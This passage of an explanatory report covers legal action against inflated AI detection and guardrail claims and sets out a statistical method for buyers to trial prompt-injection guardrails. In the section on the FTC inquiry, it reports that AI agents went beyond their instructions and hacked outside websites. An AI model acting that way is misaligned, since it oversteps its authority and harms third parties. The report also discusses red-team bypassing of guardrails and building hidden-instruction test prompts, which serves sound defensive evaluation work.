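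The last factor causes the most difficulty for AI tools. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. An assurance company could truthfully advertise "no misalignment found" after an afternoon of weak tests. But a reasonable buyer might infer that the tests would probably have found any misalignment, and the company would need evidence for that too. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect a company from FTC action.

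### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other models.

Workado's tool used an AI model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

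The students also published their test results. Workado advertised the 98.3% accuracy from their test on academic writing to people who mostly wrote marketing copy. On non-academic text, the highest accuracy the students reported was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on such text.

The 98.3% came from a held-out test, so Workado could have defended it as a figure for research abstracts. It was misleading because customers submitted other kinds of text.

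The FTC also made a mistake with the numbers. When it announced the case in April 2025, it presented the tool's detection rate, the share of AI texts it flagged, as its accuracy. The FTC said that independent testing had found an accuracy of just 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 53% detection rate and the 74.5% accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would have flagged about half. The testing was independent only in that the students had no part in Workado's advertising.

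Workado's claim still fails, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%. But a regulator that polices detection rates needs staff who won't confuse them with accuracy.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, lasts 20 years. It forbids Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must have this evidence each time it repeats a claim, and must keep records of:

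- the test method, and the reasons for choosing it and its measures
- the test data, where they came from and how many cases of each kind they include
- how the company processed the test data, and how this differed from its treatment of the training data
- what it did to avoid overlap between the two
- why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including the counts of correct and incorrect decisions

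It must also keep any evidence that casts doubt on its claims, including customer complaints. The list covers most of the ways a correct detection rate can mislead, and it would suit a guardrail vendor just as well.

CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets the order as requiring new tests every time Workado makes a claim. The order requires only that the evidence be timely, but a test on text from 2023 would hardly support a claim about the models people use now.

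The order's main weakness is that buyers may never see any of these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed settlement, mentioned a requirement to describe the evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order doesn't include one. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

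Workado also paid no fine. It had to tell its subscribers about the settlement by email and send the FTC four annual reports. If it breaks the order, each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

### A weapons scanner and a face recogniser

Evolv sells AI-based weapons scanners, and by 2024 more than 800 American schools had them. That November, the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Setting a guardrail's threshold involves the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms.

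Evolv had also advertised a report by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson (2024), *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences. If these allegations are true, calling the report independent was as misleading as any of the performance claims.

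Evolv (2024) said the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged its products' core efficacy. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, and even this divided the commissioners. Holyoak (2024) opposed that term. Ferguson supported it but thought it was at the very edge of the FTC's authority, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency's main power to sue doesn't let it recover money for past deception. Another part of the law allows refunds, but under stricter conditions. An insurer that bought a guardrail because of a false claim shouldn't expect the FTC to get its money back.

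IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, claimed its software had one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. This was easy to check because NIST publishes test results for such software. IntelliVision's was not among the hundred best. Guardrails have no official ranking like this, so to check a claim about one, the FTC would have to rely on the vendor's records or find someone to run a test.

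IntelliVision also claimed "zero gender or racial bias". Ferguson (2024), in another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that people disagree about what bias means. He argued that because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might understand. One was equal error rates for different groups, which the software did not have. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, bans claims about accuracy or lack of bias that aren't backed by competent and reliable testing.

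Ferguson's reasoning could apply to vendors that advertise "secure" or "aligned" AI without defining the word. But it wouldn't cover every vague claim. For example, Akamai's promise to protect against "a broad range of AI-specific risks" commits the company to so little that modest evidence might be enough to support it.

### One severe error in 100,000

State governments can also act. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and said that at least four major hospitals had been giving it patients' data.

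The attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is correct. The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. Healthcare Dive asked the attorney general's office how it had investigated and got no reply.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it checks for errors by picking summaries at random and having a second AI model compare them with the medical records. The model flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviews it.

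This method can miss errors because the physician sees only the summaries that the second model flags. Suppose the software makes six severe errors in 300,000 summaries, or one in 50,000. If the second model catches only two of them, the company will count one error in 150,000 and honestly believe that its claim is true. To rule this out, physicians would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged summaries. By the rule of three, they would need to check about 300,000 without finding an error.

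The settlement deals with this problem by requiring disclosure. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must accompany any such metric in its advertising with an explanation of what the metric means and how the company calculated it. A hospital could then see that the physicians review only flagged summaries. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

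Vendors can leave a metric unexplained if an independent auditor's findings support the claim. This is less useful to buyers, who would have to trust an auditor the vendor hired, and paid auditors have often missed or overlooked problems.

Pieces paid no penalty, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a court will treat a breach of the agreement as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it.

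### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In the preceding months, AI developers had disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

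Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what is known about them comes from one unnamed source cited in Curi's *Scoop* (2026). According to this source, each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is requesting documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. CBS News had earlier reported that the FTC would ask METR for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

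The inquiry concerns companies that develop AI models and does not appear to extend to guardrail vendors. As of mid-October, the FTC had not said which statements or actions it thought might be illegal. But by asking for both marketing material and incident records, it could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. If it decided that a developer needed evidence for statements about its safeguards, guardrail vendors could expect the same requirement. A demand to METR might also let the FTC see material that Anthropic has redacted from METR's public reports.

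*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. On the day the FTC issued the subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If that case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what evidence a claim of AI safety needs, which the settlements with Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces did not resolve.

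### Checks before sale in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers to carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling a system it classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants or sets the price of someone's health insurance. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, accuracy and resistance to attack.

In most cases, providers will assess their own systems. They check their documents and procedures, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. Some must instead go to a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments. This requirement applies mainly to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and to some biometric systems. A CE mark on a system for screening job applicants would therefore usually mean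 that the provider had assessed the system itself.

The Act has no category for guardrails. The insurer's chatbot only looks up policies and sends email, so neither it nor its guardrail would normally need a conformity assessment. If the insurer used an AI system to set health insurance prices, the system's provider would have to show that the whole system met the Act's requirements. A company that supplied a guardrail for that system would have to give the provider the necessary information and technical access under a written agreement.

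A guardrail could also be high-risk in its own right if it served as a *safety component* in the operation of a power grid, for example. The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A filter for prompt injections might therefore not qualify, but a guardrail that stopped an AI system from sending dangerous commands to the grid might. A product that did both would be hard to classify.

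For high-risk systems, the Act requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This would help buyers, but the Act sets no minimum detection rate, and a provider could choose the metric on which its product looks best. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. A vendor that retrains its guardrail every few weeks would want to describe those updates in advance.

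The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So the EU has no record yet of how well its conformity assessments catch bad AI products.

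### Britain's assurance plan and licensed verifiers

The British government wants a market of independent firms that check other companies' AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes plans for a code of ethics, a list of the skills assurance work requires, and an £11 million fund for new methods. The government favours certifying the people who do the checking as a first step. Certification could help the insurer avoid an incompetent examiner, but it wouldn't provide a test result for any product.

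Some American proposals would give private verifiers an official role. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate in its defence. The VET AI Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would instead have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators.

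The legal defence in the California bill would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But developers, like vendors choosing a certification lab, would have reason to prefer a lenient verifier, and a careless verifier's certification would make it harder for injured people to win compensation. The state could assign verifiers at random and use repeat tests, as in the Gujarat experiment.

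### Punish afterwards or test first?

Punishing companies after they make false claims is slow. Workado's claims appeared on its website from November 2022 or earlier until June 2024, and the FTC's final order came 14 months after that. A guardrail vendor might have retrained its product a dozen times in that period. Requiring tests before sale would protect the earliest customers, but it would also delay good products, and every update could mean another delay.

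Testing first also costs more, because someone has to examine every product, including those with accurate claims. If 100 guardrails each needed four tests a year at $100,000 a test, testing would cost $40 million a year. A regulator that acts afterwards can concentrate on a few suspicious claims.

That saving is worthwhile only if the penalties deter other companies. Suppose a false claim about its detection rate would bring a vendor an extra $2 million in profit, and the vendor has a one-in-20 chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. Workado paid nothing for its first offence. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, which is much closer to the amount needed to deter false claims. But this power protects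 individual consumers, not businesses such as the insurer.

Both approaches require technical expertise, though testing products first requires more. The FTC could build its case against Workado from results the students had already published. But to test most guardrails, a regulator would need access to the product, suitable attacks and people who know how to adapt them. Hiring a testing lab for a few cases a year would be much easier than building a system to approve every product.

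Industry influence is a greater danger when vendors choose and pay their examiners, as they do with notified bodies and would with most licensed verifiers. A company can't choose which agency investigates its advertising, but the agency's priorities can change with the government. The FTC's record on AI claims has been fairly steady so far. Its commissioners approved the Evolv complaint and the IntelliVision order 5–0 before the change of administration in January 2025, and the Workado order 3–0 afterwards, when all the commissioners were Republicans.

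Neither approach deals well with claims that are too vague to disprove. The disclosure rule in the Pieces settlement applies when the company advertises a metric, so a company under such a rule could drop its numbers and call its product "highly accurate". A regulator could prevent this by requiring vendors to disclose detection rates, false-positive rates and test conditions for every product sold as a guardrail.

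Regulators who wait for complaints may also miss false claims about guardrails. Parents and teachers knew about the knife that Evolv's scanner had missed, but an insurer may never find out that its guardrail let a prompt injection through. The FTC used to send the same request for evidence to many companies in an industry at once. It stopped these "rounds" in 1984, saying that they were costly and achieved little more than individual cases, but they may be worth trying again for guardrails. The FTC could ask every vendor that advertises a detection rate for the records on the Workado list, and a vendor with a sound test should already have most of them.

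One reasonable compromise is to make vendors file those records before they sell a guardrail, without making them wait for approval. The regulator could then pay a lab to repeat a random tenth of the tests and fine vendors whose claims had no proper basis. Compulsory testing before sale makes more sense where a single failure could do great harm, as in a power grid. It would not work yet for alignment assurance, because there is no accepted test for hidden aims. But a regulator could already ask an assurance company how often its examiners find planted faults, and treat "no misalignment found" as an unproven claim if the company has never measured this.

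## How can a buyer run its own trial before signing a contract?

No regulator is likely to test a guardrail before the insurer buys it, and nobody else has the insurer's traffic. If the insurer wants to know how a product would perform in its own chatbot, it has to run a trial. Most of the work comes before any vendor switches anything on. In order, the steps are:

1. Turn the vendor's claim into a sentence that a test could prove false.
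2. Fix the pass mark and the product's settings.
3. Build a held-out test set from the company's own traffic, with two people labelling each item.
4. Run all the products on identical items.
5. Have an independent team attack the finalist.
6. Run the finalist on live traffic without letting it block anything.
7. Repeat the test after every update.

Published question lists can help the insurer decide which vendors to invite. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) suggests asking what an accuracy figure measures, whether the test included adaptive attacks and took place in the buyer's own environment, who validated it, and how testing will continue after deployment. These are good questions, but a salesperson can answer them all with assurances, so it is better to ask for a record with each answer, such as counts of attacks caught and harmless prompts flagged.

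### Turn the claim into a test

ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* credits Lakera's product with detection rates above 98% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. Nobody could refute this as it stands, because it doesn't say which attacks or where to start the clock. For a trial, the insurer could rewrite it like this:

> At the settings agreed before the trial, the product will flag at least 98% of the prompt injections in the insurer's test set and at most 0.1% of the ordinary prompts. It will add less than 150 milliseconds to 95% of requests.

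Lakera's *Evaluating Lakera Guard*, a guide for customers, gives the 0.1% and the 150 milliseconds as typical of a successful trial. The two delay figures may measure different things, such as processing time and the whole trip over the network. The guide sets no target for detection and contains only a promise of "comprehensive protection across all relevant threat types", which no test could prove false.

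Suppose the test set has 400 harmful prompts and 1,600 ordinary ones. A product that detects 98% of harmful prompts like these would miss about eight, and would miss 15 or more less than 2% of the time. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it would wrongly flag one or two ordinary prompts, and five or more about 2% of the time. The insurer can therefore announce before the trial that 15 or more misses, or five or more false positives, will count against the vendor's claim.

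A product can fall short of its advertising and still be worth buying, so the insurer also needs to set its own minimum standard and estimate what a missed attack would cost. It should write both down before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose a standard that suits the product it prefers.

Each vendor should pick one setting for the whole test. Lakera offers four levels of sensitivity and advises customers not to test with its default policy, which is the strictest. That advice is fair as long as the reported detection and false alarm rates come from the same level. Lakera also says that false positives most often arise because customers send the application's own instructions as if the user had typed them. A short rehearsal on prompts outside the test set would catch this mistake.

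### Build the test set

The ordinary prompts should be a random sample of what customers send. At the insurer's base rate, a sample of 1,600 will probably contain one or two attacks, which the labellers can move to the set of attack prompts.

Harmful prompts are harder to collect. Staff would have to read about 400,000 prompts to find 400 real attacks. They could use the attacks that the existing filter caught, but then the trial would mostly measure whether the new products catch the same attacks as the old one. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, describes a mixture that works better: simulated attacks for quantity, scenarios written by its security engineers, and anonymised records from its own AI agents for realism. The insurer could hide instructions in copies of real garage invoices.

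Two people should label every item separately, without knowing where it came from or how any product classified it. They need written rules, because the right label depends on the business. ML6 gives the example of someone who swears while filing an insurance claim after an accident. A general-purpose filter might block that message, but the insurer would want to answer it. The labels should also name the type of harm. Lakera points out that "How to build a bomb?" is dangerous content but not a prompt attack, so a product set up only to detect attacks should let it through.

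The insurer can check the labels by measuring how often the two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose each marks 20% of the items as harmful, and they agree on 94%. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

(0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.81

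Before running the products, the buyer can have a third person settle the 120 items on which the two labellers still disagree. If leaving those items out changes the products' ranking, the labelling rules were probably too vague to support a decision. At 30 seconds an item, labelling 2,000 items twice takes about 33 hours.

Public datasets are quicker, but vendors may have trained their tools on them, and the labels can be strange. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows an example from one such dataset, in which an item labeled a jailbreak asks for an answer ending in "- Shakespeare".

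The vendor shouldn't see the final test set before the settings are fixed. Under Lakera's guide, customers measure results, adjust the policy with Lakera's experts and then fine-tune it again. This is a sensible way to set up a product, but scores on the data used for tuning will overstate its performance. The insurer could give each vendor a few hundred separate items for tuning. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will receive the final prompts during the test, so the insurer should replace some of them before the next test.

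### Compare the products on the same prompts

Suppose two products reach this stage, and product A catches 372 of the 400 harmful prompts while product B catches 356. Because the insurer tested both on the same prompts, it can also count how often their results differed.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 342 | 30 |
| A misses | 14 | 14 |

The 342 attacks that both caught and the 14 that both missed are no help in choosing between them. That leaves 44 disagreements, of which A won 30. McNemar's test compares that split with what 44 tosses of a fair coin would produce. If A alone catches *b* attacks and B alone catches *c*, the statistic is

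(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14)² / 44 ≈ 5.8

If the products are equally good, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 2% that 44 fair coin tosses would split 30 to 14 or more unevenly, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead.

The totals alone would not have settled this, because the same totals would give a statistic of only 3.6 if A and B had missed completely different attacks. That is a good reason to ask for item-by-item results when a vendor supplies a comparison.

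A detects more than B but would annoy more customers, because it raises 48 false alarms on the 1,600 ordinary prompts and B raises 16. This difference is almost certainly real too, since McNemar's statistic would be 16 even if the two tools never flagged the same ordinary prompt.

Before choosing, the insurer should check whether A is better at recognising attacks or just set more strictly. It could use the tuning data to find the setting at which A, like the other tool, flags about 1% of ordinary prompts, then compare the two again on new items. If A's lead disappears, the insurer can choose on price.

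### What a missed attack has to cost

Suppose the guardrail will start on the insurer's claims line, which receives about 50,000 ordinary prompts and 50 harmful ones a day.

| Per day | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| False alarms | 1,500 | 500 |
| Time to review false alarms, at two minutes each | 50 hours | About 17 hours |

Tool A catches two more attacks a day but raises 1,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed attack does more harm, on average, than 500 false alarms. If reviewers cost $30 an hour and spend two minutes on each false alarm, each one costs $1, so a missed attack would have to cost more than $500 on average.

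If a typical miss leaks a customer's file and costs $5,000, A prevents $10,000 of harm a day for an extra $1,000. If most misses only make the chatbot say something silly and cost perhaps $50 each, A prevents $100 of harm a day for the same $1,000, and B is better. The average cost of a miss should include attacks that the model would refuse without any guardrail, which cost nothing. If the model refuses nine in ten, the successful attacks must cost at least $5,000 each for A to be worth the extra money.

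The $500 break-even cost is a rough figure. A's detection rate is four percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points. A could therefore catch between 0.4 and 3.6 more attacks a day, so the break-even cost could be anywhere from about $280 to $2,600. If the insurer's estimate of the cost falls in that range, it needs a larger test or some other reason to choose.

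The insurer can also reduce the cost of misses. NSS Labs recommends combining detection with verification where certainty is required. For example, the insurer could block the chatbot from emailing files to any address that isn't already on the policy. Far fewer misses would then be expensive, and B would probably be enough.

### Attack the finalist, then watch it on live traffic

The test set can't show how well the finalist would resist a persistent attacker, so the insurer should hire people to attack it for a fixed number of hours. Mindgard, which sells this service, says it has yet to find a guardrail its testers couldn't bypass. If so, the insurer will learn more from how long the attackers take to get through than from whether they do.

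The insurer may need written permission for this. Under CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions*, only the customer's employees may use a product during an evaluation, and customers may not carry out stress tests. Check Point's *Terms of Service* forbid customers from letting others use its cloud services. The insurer also has little time, because Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) limits evaluations to 30 days unless the company agrees to a longer period, and Lakera allows two to four weeks for a full trial. If the insurer starts labelling on the first day of the trial, it could run out of time before the attackers begin their tests.

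The next step is shadow mode, which Decagon's *What is guardrail evaluation* describes as running a guardrail on live traffic and logging what it would have blocked. Staff can then count false alarms on real customers without affecting them. A two-week trial would cover weekends, and a trial during a storm, when customers file thousands of unusual claims, would be even more informative.

Decagon says shadow mode also measures detection, but detection is much harder to measure. If B is the finalist, it lets through about five or six attacks a day among some 49,500 unflagged prompts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those prompts at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding an attack. Running A alongside B would reveal some of B's misses, but not the attacks that both products miss. Both missed 14 attacks in the trial, compared with about three if their misses had been unrelated. The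 insurer can get a better estimate by having its own staff send known attacks through test accounts at random times.

### Delay, logs, failures and data

The trial should also measure delay, and the average alone isn't enough. Red Hat ran two guardrails on the same labelled prompts. One looks for fixed text patterns, and the other uses a small language model called DeBERTa.

| | Text patterns | DeBERTa |
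|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| False-positive rate | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% | 21 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat describes DeBERTa as about three times slower, which is true of the median, but it was about 14 times slower for the slowest 5% of prompts. If an agent needs ten checks per task, and each has an independent 5% chance of being that slow, about 40% of tasks will include at least one slow check. The timings come from a laptop, so the insurer would have to repeat the measurement on its own equipment at its busiest hour.

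The insurer also needs to know what happens when the guardrail stops working. Some products then let everything through, and others block everything. Check Point aims to keep its "AI Application Security" service available 99.5% of the time each month, which allows for about 3.6 hours of downtime. In that time, the claims line would receive seven or eight unchecked attacks if the product lets everything through, or refuse 7,500 customers if it blocks everything. Testers can find out which it does by cutting the connection. They should also try a very large file and a file type that the product can't read.

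Logs should record the product's version, its setting, the score and the reason for each decision, in a form the insurer can export. Privacy features can complicate this. Check Point (2026), in a data sheet on the product it bought with Lakera, says the service doesn't display the name of the user who sent a prompt and masks personal details it detects. This protects customers, but an investigator would need another way to connect an alert to a conversation, such as a session number. The trial should include one investigation from start to finish.

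According to the same data sheet, Check Point keeps data from the cloud version for the length of the subscription and three months afterwards. Customers choose whether it is stored in the EU, the United States or Singapore, and they can delete prompts or restrict how long the service keeps them. They can also run the product on their own servers, which would suit a trial that uses real medical claims.

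### Retest after updates

The insurer can't count on hearing about every update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to AI models and found that none let an outsider confirm that the model in use is the one covered by the company's published safety tests. Only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

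This affects the insurer's chatbot, which runs on such a model, and also the guardrail if it uses one. Trial results may also not carry over from one host to another. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter, on by default, to OpenAI models that don't have it when customers buy them directly from OpenAI.

The insurer can rerun its test set after each announced update and run a smaller set every night to detect unannounced ones. McNemar's test works here too, with the old and new versions in place of A and B. Running the unchanged product twice first shows how much its answers vary without an update. Staff should then look at which items changed, since the updated product could catch ten more jailbreaks and miss ten more hidden instructions without changing the total.

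### Terms that forbid publishing the results

Other buyers would benefit from the insurer's results, but the vendor's terms may forbid sharing them. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after the database researcher David DeWitt. According to *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested several databases in 1982 and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university didn't fire him, but vendors, with the exception of IBM, soon began to ban customers from publishing test results.

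The bans lasted for decades. They are a main reason research papers compare unnamed products with labels like "DBMS-X", according to Olsson and Xin's *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). The article announced that their company, Databricks, had dropped its own ban. Databricks had just set an official benchmark record, so it had little to fear from comparisons at the time. It also added a clause under which any vendor that benchmarks its product loses the right to stop Databricks from doing the same in return. Its competitor Snowflake then made a similar change, according to Cube's *DeWitt clause or can you benchmark a database*. Amazon had such a clause by early 2020, when *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* quoted it.

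DeWitt clauses are common in the terms of companies that now sell AI security.

| Vendor | Rule on test results |
|---|---|
| Cisco | No publishing, and no telling any third party, without written permission |
| Palo Alto Networks | No publishing, even if a contractor ran the test |
| CrowdStrike | No publishing and no competitive benchmarking, but customers may compare products for internal use |
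| Check Point | No ban in its cloud terms |
| Amazon | Publishing allowed with enough detail to repeat the test; Amazon may then test the customer's products |

The Cisco rule comes from *AI Defense OD*, the company's terms for its AI firewall, and the Amazon rule comes from ConductAtlas' *Benchmark Reciprocity Clause*. Cisco's wording is the strictest, since it would stop the insurer from telling even one other insurer how the product performed. Palo Alto Networks' ban seems inconsistent with the company's own research, because its Unit 42 team published the comparison of three unnamed cloud platforms described earlier.

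Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine AI model companies as restricting benchmarking in their terms, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to build competing products, a ban that a company could interpret broadly enough to cover a test. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

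Vendors reasonably worry that a careless tester will publish an unfair score, as NSS Labs did to CrowdStrike in 2017. Giving vendors a right of reply would address this without silencing competent testers.

### What to put in the contract

The law firm Shumaker says in *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark* that buyers who can't specify how AI will be tested before deployment, after updates and when conditions change are "buying puffery". Standard terms offer buyers little protection. Check Point provides its cloud services "as is". If availability falls below target, the customer gets three or ten extra days of service, but there is no equivalent for missed attacks. Palo Alto Networks warrants that its subscriptions will perform materially as its published specifications describe. If one doesn't, the company will correct it or, failing that, refund the prepaid fees for the faulty part.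 This warranty probably wouldn't cover an advertised detection rate that isn't in those specifications.

The insurer can't fix this by adding a detection rate to its purchase order. Palo Alto Networks' agreement rejects any purchase-order terms that add to it, and CrowdStrike ignores them unless one of its authorised signatories has signed the order. The promise has to be in the contract itself. TechTarget notes that a provider can change a separate policy document whenever it likes, while a change to the contract needs both sides to agree. Not every contract requires that agreement, though, since Check Point's terms let the company revise them at any time.

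A negotiated clause for product A might read like this:

> The vendor will give 14 days' notice of any change to the model, its rules or its thresholds, except in an emergency. Each quarter the insurer will test the product on 400 new attacks and 1,600 new ordinary prompts. The product must flag at least 360 of the attacks and no more than 64 of the ordinary prompts. If the product fails, the vendor has 30 days to correct it, after which the insurer may cancel and recover its unused fees. The insurer may use outside testers and export its logs. It may publish its results and method after giving the vendor 30 days to reply.

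The marks are looser than A's trial results (372 and 48) to allow for chance. If A stayed as good as it was in the trial, it would miss each mark about once in 100 tests. If its detection rate fell to 88%, it would still pass the detection mark about one time in eight, so a single pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

Some vendors also let customers postpone updates. Cisco allows this for installations that run partly on the customer's own equipment, but takes no responsibility for security incidents that result from the delay. The insurer should therefore retest within a day or two rather than leave an old version running for a month. The insurer must also answer to its own regulators. Zscaler's *Artificial Intelligence Addendum* promises reasonable help and information if a regulator asks about the AI in its products, and other vendors could offer the same.

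A large insurer may well get most of these terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are already pushing for defined service descriptions and performance-based terms. A company with 20 employees will usually have to accept the standard contract or find another vendor.

### What a small buyer can do

Even an afternoon's trial can rule out a bad product. If a guardrail flags 15 of 100 ordinary prompts, the buyer can reject it without further testing. But a trial of that size can't rank two decent products.

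EvalHub, the open-source tool that Red Hat used, is free and runs on a laptop. Each of the two tests above took three minutes or less. The built-in tests use public datasets, but a buyer with some technical skill can use its own data instead. The buyer specifies which column of a file holds the prompts, which holds the labels, and which labels mean "block". OpenAI offers a similar tool for testing its own guardrails, and that tool takes a separate label for each type of problem.

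Small buyers can also share the work. Five insurers could each contribute 80 attacks and 320 ordinary prompts, with customers' details removed, and together have a test as large as the one in the example. Each would spend about seven hours on labelling. They should check the results for each company's prompts as well as the total, in case one of them has unusual customers.

Under terms like Cisco's, the five couldn't tell each other how a product did. It would be simpler for their trade association to run the trial under an agreement with each vendor that lets it share the results with members. Shared tests can also have restrictions. MLCommons has a safety test with more than 24,000 prompts per language, but its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* strictly prohibit publishing unofficial results from it. An association that writes its own test can set its own rules, and a vendor that wants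 the members' business has a reason to accept them.
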